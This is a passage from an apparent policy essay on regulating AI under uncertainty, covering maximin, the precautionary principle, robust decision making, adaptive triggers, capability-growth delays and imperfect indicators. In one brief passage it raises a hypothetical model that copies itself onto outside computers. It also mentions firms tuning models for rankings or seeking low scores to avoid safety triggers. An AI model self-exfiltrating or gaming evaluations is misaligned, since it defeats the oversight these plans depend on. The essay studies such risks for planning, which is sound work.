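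In the first two situations, conventional cost-benefit analysis may already recommend preventing the worst case, so maximin adds little. The third requires some knowledge of the probabilities. Missing probabilities are a reason to use maximin only in the fourth, and even there Sunstein sees a problem if prevention is very expensive or means giving up very large gains.

In his 2024 article, Sunstein turns this into a rough cost-benefit test that needs no probabilities. Maximin makes most sense when it avoids a much worse worst case, when the options don't differ hugely in their possible gains, and when following the rule doesn't sacrifice too much. In the original table, building passes this test against waiting because it improves the worst case by 60 points and gives up only 2 in the other states. Restricting does badly against building because it improves the worst case by only 10 points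 and gives up 8 if AI is slow and 38 if it is benign. Restricting is therefore the maximin choice, but Sunstein's conditions for using maximin favor building.

### Does AI meet the conditions?

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an essay in Lawfare, the legal scholar Matthew Tokson (2024) calls AI "a prime example" of a technology to which regulators should apply maximin. He is responding to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that estimates of extinction risk are too weak to justify restrictions. He notes that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. He prefers meaningful regulation now to waiting for better figures, because AI's future is uncertain and most experts see a substantial chance of catastrophe. He supported SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on the developers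 of the most advanced models. The state's governor vetoed it later in the month the essay appeared.

Tokson argues persuasively that the lack of an exact figure doesn't excuse doing nothing. It is less clear that AI meets Rawls's second condition, since many people care a great deal about what AI could add to health and income. Tokson acknowledges that regulation might be unjustified if the benefits it would block probably outweigh the harms.

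He also relies on a survey in which, by his account, a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. If 10 percent is good enough to act on, a planner can use it in an ordinary calculation and doesn't need maximin. If the chance of dangerous AI in the invented table is 10 percent, building is the best option. If it is 3 percent, the median from the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, waiting is narrowly the best, so neither figure supports restricting.

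Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI's threat to human survival. They also argue that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing preventive measures when delay could cause irreversible harm. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. Even if they are right about the duty, a government would still have to choose whether to try to meet it by building capacity or by restricting AI.

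The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* describes a weak version of the principle, which applies only to serious or irreversible damage, and a strong version, which has no such limit and requires people who want to do something to show that it is safe. Druzin and colleagues' argument is closer to the weak version.

### Catastrophe on both sides

A common objection to precaution is that precautions can be dangerous, just as doing nothing can. The fourth state is one example. Sunstein gives another, in which a new technology offers a small or unknown chance of a "miracle", and losing that miracle may be as bad as suffering a catastrophe. For instance, if benign AI would have cured a common cancer, people would die because it was restricted.

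This objection is a serious problem for the strong precautionary principle, under which neither AI companies nor the government restricting them could prove their plans safe. Maximin avoids the problem by comparing the dangers. In the table with four states, it favors building because that is the only option that avoids a loss of 100 or more in every state. The objection can therefore lead to a better policy if planners look for options with no catastrophe on either side. For example, safety requirements like those in SB 1047 might slow a careful developer much less than a ban would. But if every available policy could end in human extinction, the worst outcomes would all be equal and maximin couldn't rank the policies.

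### Everything except the worst

Maximin also ignores how good the other outcomes are. If waiting on benign AI were worth 10,000 points instead of 10, a planner using maximin would still restrict. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines that you find a plastic bag in a park, and a friend who knows no more about it than you do offers you a bet. You pay him a penny if the bag contains a red tetrahedron inscribed "R.H.S." in green ink, and otherwise he pays you a million pounds. Under maximin you should refuse, to be sure of keeping the penny.

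One repair is to compare the second-worst outcomes when the worst are equal, then the third-worst, and so on. This correctly ranks policy A above policy C, but, as Gustafsson notes, the decision then depends on how the planner divides the states. The repair also doesn't help with the bag, because the worst outcomes there differ by a penny.

Sunstein's conditions don't support using maximin for the bag, since losing a penny is no disaster and a million pounds is a lot to give up. He applies the same reasoning to a technology whose best case is $2 billion a year in net benefits and whose worst case is a loss of $10 million. Maximin would require a ban, but a government that can easily absorb a $10 million loss shouldn't impose one. He also doesn't think a society should try to eliminate every hazard with a catastrophic worst case, because it might have no resources left for dangers that are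 nearly certain.

Economists have objected that only someone with an unlimited fear of loss would use maximin, since anyone else would accept a tiny chance of disaster in return for a large gain. Sunstein replies that this assumes the person knows the chance is tiny, which by definition she doesn't under Knightian uncertainty. His reply answers the objection in theory, but he concedes that complete Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation, and a regulator who can say that the chance is between 1 and 5 percent doesn't need to act as if she knew nothing.

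### How likelihood comes back

The most damaging objection is that a planner could always add another state to the list, such as one in which building capacity provokes a nuclear war. If she includes everything imaginable, every option has a terrible worst case. To keep the list useful, she has to leave out far-fetched possibilities, which takes the same rough judgement about likelihood as choosing scenarios. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic is one such judgement. Anthropic makes another when it says the situation it fears has not yet arisen but "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for" it.

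Dominitz and Manski accept that the chosen action can depend heavily on the list. They want planners neither to claim knowledge nobody has by making the list too short nor to disregard credible information by making it too long. They admit that words such as "credible" and "realistic" are vague, so they propose starting with very weak assumptions, strengthening them step by step, and seeing what each stronger assumption rules out.

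One defence of these rules is that deciding whether a possibility belongs on the list is easier than giving it a probability. Someone who puts the chance of dangerous AI at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent can agree to include it. But they may disagree about including the fourth state, and under maximin that choice determines whether the government restricts or builds. Judging a state likely enough to list can therefore affect the decision as much as giving it a precise probability would.

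The planner also has to decide whether to judge decisions one at a time or together. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out that the precautionary principle can give opposite answers in the two cases. Suppose regulators intervene only when the chance of disaster is above 1 percent, and each new AI model adds 0.1 percent. If they judged each model separately, they would approve them all. But fifty models together carry a chance of nearly 5 percent, so regulators who considered them as a group would intervene. The principle includes no rule for choosing between these approaches, and Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take the longer view.

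### What a planner needs instead of probabilities

Every rule requires a list of states that the planner can defend. The other requirements differ.

| Rule | What the planner has to know or decide |
|---|---|
| Maximin | Each option's worst outcome, and which of these is least bad |
| Maximax | Each option's best outcome, and which of these is best |
| Minimax regret | How good every outcome is, and all the options worth comparing |
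| Equal weighting | How good every outcome is, and why the states deserve equal weight |
| Hurwicz's compromise | How good the best and worst outcomes are, and how much weight to give each |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule | How good every outcome is, and which probabilities are reasonable |

Maximin requires the least information, since a planner can often tell which of two disasters is worse without measuring either. But to check whether maximin is sensible, she needs to know roughly how much worse one disaster is and what she would have to give up to avoid it.

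As in break-even analysis, the choice also depends on how well a policy would work. If building capacity reduced the loss from dangerous AI to 60 points rather than 40, planners using minimax regret or equal weighting would restrict instead.

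## Testing plans against many futures and changing them in time

Maximin and competing decision rules start from a short list of states, and adding one state can change which policy they select. In robust decision making, planners test each policy against a very long list of possible futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and revise it to cope with them. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, recommend running a model hundreds or thousands of times to see how a plan performs, instead of using the model to describe one best-estimate future.

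The idea came partly out of an argument at RAND about computer simulations of war. In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands and Britain sent a fleet to take them back. Everyone knew which forces each side had, and the voyage left weeks for analysis, so sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the battle. The modellers refused, saying their simulations were meant to provide insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what insight was worth if nobody trusted the model behind it to predict. Supporters of robust decision making think this was the wrong question, because a simulation that can't predict the winner may still help an admiral choose a fleet that can survive surprises, such as the missile attack in which the British lost a ship.

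### How the method works

Conventional analysis asks people to agree on what the future will be like and then finds the best plan for it. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, describes an approach that asks them to agree on a plan, even if they still disagree about the future. It has five steps:

1. The participants list the uncertainties they can't control, the measures they could take, the ways in which measures lead to results, and the yardsticks for judging those results.
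2. Analysts build a model from this list and run every plan through many combinations of the uncertainties.
3. They search the failures for features in common, which Popper calls scenario discovery.
4. The participants change the plans to deal with those failures, and the analysts run the model again.
5. The participants compare the remaining plans by their regret in each future.

Officials use probabilities only at the last step, and only if those probabilities would change their choice. They ask what they would have to believe to prefer one plan to another, rather than what will happen.

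### Sixteen futures

Suppose AI that can break into most computer networks will arrive in 2, 4, 8 or 16 years, and a clear warning will come 6 months, 1 year, 2 years or 4 years beforehand. These combine to make 16 possible futures. A safeguard, such as rebuilding the networks that control the power grid, takes three years.

The government has three plans. It can start now, wait for the warning, or do two years of groundwork now (such as design and testing) and begin the last year's work when the warning comes. The table shows which plans finish in time.

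| AI arrives in | Half a year's warning | 1 year's warning | 2 years' warning | 4 years' warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | None | None | None | None |
| 4 years | Start now | Start now, groundwork | Start now, groundwork | All three |
| 8 years | Start now | Start now, groundwork | Start now, groundwork | All three |
| 16 years | Start now | Start now, groundwork | Start now, groundwork | All three |

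Starting now succeeds in 12 futures, groundwork in 9 and waiting in 3.

The work takes three years, so starting now fails only when AI arrives in two. Waiting fails whenever the warning is shorter than three years. It also fails when AI is two years away and the warning is four years, because that warning has already come and only two years remain. Groundwork fails when AI arrives in two years or the warning is only half a year.

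These causes suggest ways to improve the plans. If engineers could cut the last stage from a year to six months, groundwork would succeed in 12 futures, as many as starting now. If they could build the whole safeguard in two years, starting now would succeed in all 16. A government might get more from paying for faster construction than for a better forecast.

Starting now does at least as well as groundwork in every future, so cost is the only reason to choose groundwork. Suppose the safeguard costs $10 billion, of which the groundwork costs $2 billion. If AI arrives in 16 years, a government that started now would finish 13 years early, and its safeguard might protect against the wrong kind of attack. Doing only the groundwork keeps the other $8 billion uncommitted until officials know more. The two plans give different results only when the warning is half a year and AI is at least four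 years away. So to choose between them, the government needs to judge whether the warning could be that short, but it does not need to settle the rest of the argument about dates.

Success in 12 of 16 futures does not mean a 75 percent chance of success. That reading gives each future the same weight, which is as hard to defend here as it was for three states. The count also depends on which arrival times the planner tests. If the planner had tested arrival in 1, 2, 4 and 8 years, starting now would have succeeded in 8 of the 16 futures. With arrival in 4, 8, 12 and 16 years, it would have succeeded in all 16.

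What causes a plan to fail is a more reliable finding than the number of futures in which it fails. A plan to start now fails if AI arrives in less than three years, however many of the tested futures fall on each side of that threshold. But a planner who tested only arrivals in 4, 8, 12 and 16 years would miss the threshold, so likelihood still matters when she chooses which dates to test.

### Thousands of futures

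A person can see what the failures have in common in a grid of 16 futures, but ten uncertainties with four possible values each produce more than a million combinations. Analysts usually run a sample that covers the range of every uncertainty evenly, then use an algorithm to search for patterns. The Patient Rule Induction Method, which Popper mentions, trims the ranges a little at a time until most of the remaining futures are failures. This produces a description of the conditions in which the plan fails, such as "less than a year's warning and a safeguard that takes more than three years".

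Planners have used the method on the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people and irrigates more than five million acres. The US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the river studied its future with RAND's help and published the results in 2012. One of their measures was whether Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, would stay above 1,000 feet. It tended to fall below that level when the river's long-term average flow was below 15 million acre-feet a year and the average during one eight-year drought was below 13 million. People who disagree about climate change can still agree to watch those two averages.

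The best-known defence example is more modest. In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (2016), Lempert, Warren and colleagues warn that the Pentagon's usual planning may fail because it relies on predictions. As a proof of concept, they tried robust decision making on the choice of air-launched munitions, looking for purchases that would do well across a wide range of threats and budgets. The study shows that analysts can apply the method to buying weapons, but not that the Pentagon bought better ones as a result.

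Popper illustrates the final comparison with a chart adapted from a 2009 RAND study of Israel's natural gas. It shows the regret of four plans when the odds of a stressful future are between 1 in 100 and 100 to 1. Regret is the percentage by which a plan's expected cost exceeds that of the cheapest plan at the same odds. Plan 1 does worse than the others at almost all odds. Plan 2 does well if the stressful future is unlikely, and plan 4 does well if it is likely. Plan 3 is second best at most odds, so an analyst seeking the best plan for a single forecast would probably discard it. But a minister who has no idea of the odds has a good reason to choose it, and one who is confident about them can still choose plan 2 or plan 4.

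A plan can have low regret and still turn out badly. If AI arrives in two years, all three plans in the grid fail, so none has any regret compared with the others. Popper also warns that the best available plan may still be disagreeable.

The method is harder to apply to AI than to a river, because hydrologists have good models of rivers, but nobody has a tested model of how AI capability leads to damage. Popper suggests asking experts to write down what they think causes what, and then running the plans under each expert's version. He answers the objection that such models are arbitrary by noting that officials already use them without writing them down. That is a good reason to write them down, but it doesn't make them right, and running a mistaken model a thousand times won't correct it. Including experts who disagree about the causes gives some protection, as long as at least one of them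 is roughly right.

### Whether scenarios improve decisions

There is limited evidence that these methods lead to better decisions. In an experiment published in 2017, Min Gong and colleagues asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using software that showed them either scenarios or a forecast. The people who saw scenarios more often chose strategies that did well across the full range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst ones. The experiment shows that scenarios can change people's choices, but whether the new choices are better depends on whether the worst futures deserved the extra attention.

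Scenarios can also distort judgement. In his long study of political experts, Philip Tetlock found that working through scenarios led some of them to give probabilities that added up to well over 100 percent. Each detailed story made its outcome seem more likely. A planner who uses scenarios to avoid estimating probabilities may therefore unknowingly end up with less accurate ones.

Large organisations have their own difficulties with scenarios. Popper describes how the Pentagon negotiated a shared set among all the armed services. Once they had approved it, nobody wanted to reopen the argument, because a new scenario might make some service's favourite programme look bad. The process was supposed to make planners consider uncertainty, but it ended up excluding any scenario outside the approved set. Popper also notes that governments often announce foresight offices with great publicity and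 then neglect them, and that the ones that last are those whose work other departments ask for. He knows of no complete example of his own proposal in the US national security system.

Sarma and colleagues add that officials have made little use of forecasts, partly because forecasts rarely show what difference a decision would make. A minister told that an event has a 20 percent chance doesn't learn whether her policy would reduce that chance to 5 percent or leave it unchanged. The grid avoids this problem by listing results for each plan. Its users still need the authority to change the plan, which participants in scenario workshops often lack.

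### Finding the assumptions a plan depends on

Assumption-based planning needs no model. RAND developed it mainly to help the US Army with medium- and long-term plans, according to RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Planners list everything an existing plan assumes, including unstated assumptions. They then pick out the load-bearing assumptions, those that would ruin the plan if false, and ask which could fail during the plan's lifetime.

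Australia's plan to buy nuclear-powered submarines would be a good one to test. It presumably depends on submarines remaining hard to find. If AGI makes it easier to find enemy forces than to hide one's own, as Mitre warns it might, that assumption could fail before the first Australian-built submarine arrives in the early 2040s.

The planners would then prepare three things:

- a signpost, which is an event that would show the assumption starting to fail, such as an allied exercise in which AI tracks a submarine for several days;
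- a shaping action, which makes failure less likely, such as research into decoys;
- a hedging action, which limits the damage if the assumption fails anyway, such as a contract that allows the navy to cancel later boats.

The navy can do all this without estimating the probability that AI will make submarines easy to detect, but a shipyard will charge more for a contract that the navy can cancel.

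### Adaptive pathways

An adaptive pathway is a sequence of measures. For each measure, planners estimate what conditions will make it stop working, which measure should replace it, and how long the replacement will take to put in place. Popper describes such a plan as a series of "if–then" statements, written before the first measure begins. Many organisations have a plan B but work out how and when to switch to it only after plan A has gone wrong.

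Suppose a sea wall will protect a town until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, and the barrier that would replace it takes 20 years to build. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, the town has to start building when the rise reaches 30 centimetres. If it rises by 2 centimetres a year, the town has to start at 10 centimetres. When to act therefore depends on where the old measure fails, how long the new one takes, and how fast conditions are changing.

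A trigger is an observable event that planners agree in advance will make them review or change the plan. Triggers are harder to choose for AI than for sea level rise, which is slow and easy to measure, because AI improves quickly and people disagree about how to measure its progress.

### Which evidence should change which policy

Sarma and colleagues divide policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Some are useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, or through a completely different technology. These include government expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking their progress, and forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only for certain arrival dates. For example, imposing strict safety requirements now makes sense only if powerful AI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it is not.

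A common argument for acting on early dates is that preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. If powerful AI doesn't arrive until 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will at least have good testers and expert staff. Sarma and colleagues also give the opposing case, that rules introduced too early can protect large companies from small ones, slow down useful products and discourage research, and that nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. They add that the argument for early preparation can justify almost any amount of spending. They propose looking first for measures that are useful across many dates, then matching each remaining policy to the relevant evidence.

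Security policy should respond to what an AI system can do before anyone releases it, so officials need access to unreleased systems. Sarma and colleagues think officials should plan on the earlier of the plausible dates. They add that a capability shown in a laboratory doesn't always favour attackers in practice, so testers should also consider what else an attacker would need.

They think support for research, computing and training should continue steadily whatever anyone believes about when AI will arrive, because stopping and starting is expensive. This is their most debatable recommendation. It treats American leadership in AI as a goal, and people who fear losing control of AI would say that faster progress is part of the danger. A policy that brings AI's arrival forward from four years to two moves the government into the row of the grid where every plan fails.

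The government can adjust labour policy as it sees jobs, wages and productivity change. But it has to prepare in advance, because expanding unemployment insurance or retraining takes years of legislation and administration. Sarma and colleagues also warn that if AI quickly automates a wide range of office work, retraining may not help because there may be too few new jobs to train for.

### Alarms and automatic responses

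Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers such as an AI system that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or the automation of more than half of AI research. Either should lead planners to revise assumptions based on late dates for transformative AI, though they would still have to work out what to do instead.

Sarma and colleagues decided against tripwires, which are thresholds that set off a response automatically. They think the right threshold is too hard to choose in advance, people will dispute what it means when AI crosses it, and the right response will depend on circumstances nobody can foresee. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were expected to challenge it for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy.

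Xavier takes the opposite view on public institutions' own use of AI. He wants certain capabilities or patterns of misuse to automatically trigger stricter limits on access, independent review, closer human supervision or suspension. He would also review the rules every three or six months. Automatic responses would prevent officials from delaying action when it is politically awkward. The history that Sarma and colleagues cite can also support him, since governments may have ignored those milestones because nothing obliged them to respond.

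The two positions are easier to reconcile if the harm a mistaken response would do determines how automatic it is. A trigger could automatically require a company to give government testers access within two weeks, because a false alarm would waste only a little time. Wrongly banning a product because of one test result would do much more harm, so a minister should decide on a ban after hearing from the testers.

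Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds that trigger stronger protections, but these mainly govern what each company does with its own models. If a model copied itself onto outside computers but couldn't improve itself, several companies and agencies would have to act together, perhaps without having discussed it before. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could avoid a shared disaster by contributing enough money. When they didn't know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, because each player doubted that the others would contribute.

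Mengesha proposes a public registry of if-then plans. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would state what they would do in a set of scenarios, what would trigger those actions, and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act once their own trigger was met.

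Comparing the plans would be useful even if nobody enforced them, since it would show, for example, whether two agencies were relying on the same small team of experts. The bond is riskier because it gives a company a financial reason to deny that the trigger has been met, much as Anthropic's earlier safety policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous. A bond could work only if someone outside the company decided whether the trigger had been met.

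### What happens while a law is on its way

A trigger is useful only if the response arrives in time. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the growth during a delay is

growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

The table measures capability by METR's task lengths and uses two of the estimated doubling times.

| Delay before the response takes effect | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
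|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 11-fold |

Suppose a government wants a law in force by the time AI can complete two-week projects, or 80 hours of work, and the law takes 24 months to draft, pass and bring into effect. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, work on the law has to start when AI can complete 75-minute tasks, six doublings short of 80 hours. If it doubles every seven months, work has to start at a little over seven hours. AI has already passed both points, since METR credited one system with at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. A government that started at 16 hours would finish about 15 months late in the faster case and about 8 months late in the slower one.

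These figures assume the trend continues, which it may not, and a system that can complete tasks 64 times as long is not necessarily 64 times as dangerous. But the example shows why RAND's first trigger, AI that completes projects lasting several weeks, would come much too late to start writing a law that had to be ready for such systems.

The government can set the trigger earlier and act on weaker evidence, or it can shorten the delay. A legislature could pass a law now that has no effect until a named official declares that the trigger has been met, with three months for companies to comply. If capability doubles every four months, it would grow 1.7-fold before the rules applied, instead of 64-fold. This is similar to the groundwork plan in the grid, except that the government prepares a statute instead of a power network. Legislators would be writing rules for systems they had never seen,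 so they should limit the standby law to broadly useful powers such as inspection and compulsory reporting.

Slow monitoring adds to the delay. If officials review the evidence once a year, they may not notice that AI has crossed a threshold until 12 months later, when capability could have grown 8-fold. Sarma and colleagues say that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities appear in the late 2020s. Even with Xavier's six-monthly review, capability could grow almost threefold before anyone noticed.

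### Triggers that nobody can check

The two triggers that Sarma and colleagues suggest have different measurement problems. One trigger is AI completing projects that last several weeks. These are far longer than METR's current tests can measure, so AI could pass this trigger without any test showing it.

This happens to fixed tests in general. MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, dates from 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43 percent and human experts about 90. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent by 2023, and many leading systems since have scored in the high 80s. A trigger set at 85 percent would have gone off in 2023, but one set at 95 percent might never go off, even if AI became far more capable. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend tests with new questions every month, tests that generate questions as they run, and questions that developers never see. A government could also add a second trigger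 to its plan, requiring officials to find a harder test once the best systems score above 80 percent on the current one.

Outsiders can't measure the share of AI research that AI does, because only the companies can see how many experiments AI agents run, how much code they write and which research problems they handle. Anthropic's figure, for example, relies on ratings by its own models. Another company could count lines of code instead of decisions and get a very different figure. A threshold of "more than half" therefore means little unless it specifies what to count.

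Companies also have reasons to choose a flattering measure. Sarma and colleagues cite Meta, which submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public ranking. That version differed substantially from the one Meta released. If a high score triggered safety precautions, companies could instead be tempted to seek a low one. Sarma and colleagues want companies to record the automation of their research in a common format so that they could share the records with regulators later. They acknowledge that no company wants to go first, and think an industry agreement or the government may have to set the standard.

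Using several imperfect indicators together can help. Suppose a government has three independent indicators, each of which misses a real jump in capability 30 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time.

| The government responds when | Chance of missing a real jump | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One particular indicator goes off | 30% | 10% |
| Any of the three goes off | 3% | 27% |
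| At least two go off | 22% | 3% |

For a minor response such as an inspection, the government can act on any one indicator, because it will then rarely miss a jump and can tolerate the false alarms. Before a drastic response such as a ban, it may prefer to wait for two. The calculation depends on the indicators being independent. Three figures from the same company could all be wrong for the same reason, so at least one indicator should come from outside testers.

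### If AI arrives very soon

The most serious objection to adaptive plans is that planners may not have time to observe a change, agree on what it means and respond. Sarma and colleagues concede that if the shortest timelines are right, most of the research and institutions they recommend would come too late.

They reply that this is a reason to hurry and to start with whatever can be ready soonest. They also argue that lacking a monitoring system when it's needed is far worse than building one that proves unnecessary. The second argument works only if there is enough time to finish the system, so someone who is confident that AGI will arrive in two years can still reject it.

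In the grid, starting now, waiting and laying groundwork all fail if AI arrives in two years, so those futures give no reason to prefer one of the three. The government can choose between them using only the other 12 futures, even if it thinks two years is quite likely. It should then look separately for measures that take less than two years, such as a standby law, a list of people to call at each AI company, manual controls for the power grid or an agreed way for testers to examine an unreleased model.

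That answer is less convincing when money and staff are limited. If a ministry has 50 people who understand AI, those who spend three years on a safeguard can't also spend the next six months on emergency measures. The more likely the ministry thinks AGI is to arrive within two years, the more people it should assign to the emergency measures, so its plan still depends on that estimate. But the estimate may not need to be precise. Writing the contact list and drafting the standby law might occupy ten people for six months, and a ministry that thought AGI was probably 20 years away could still spare them.
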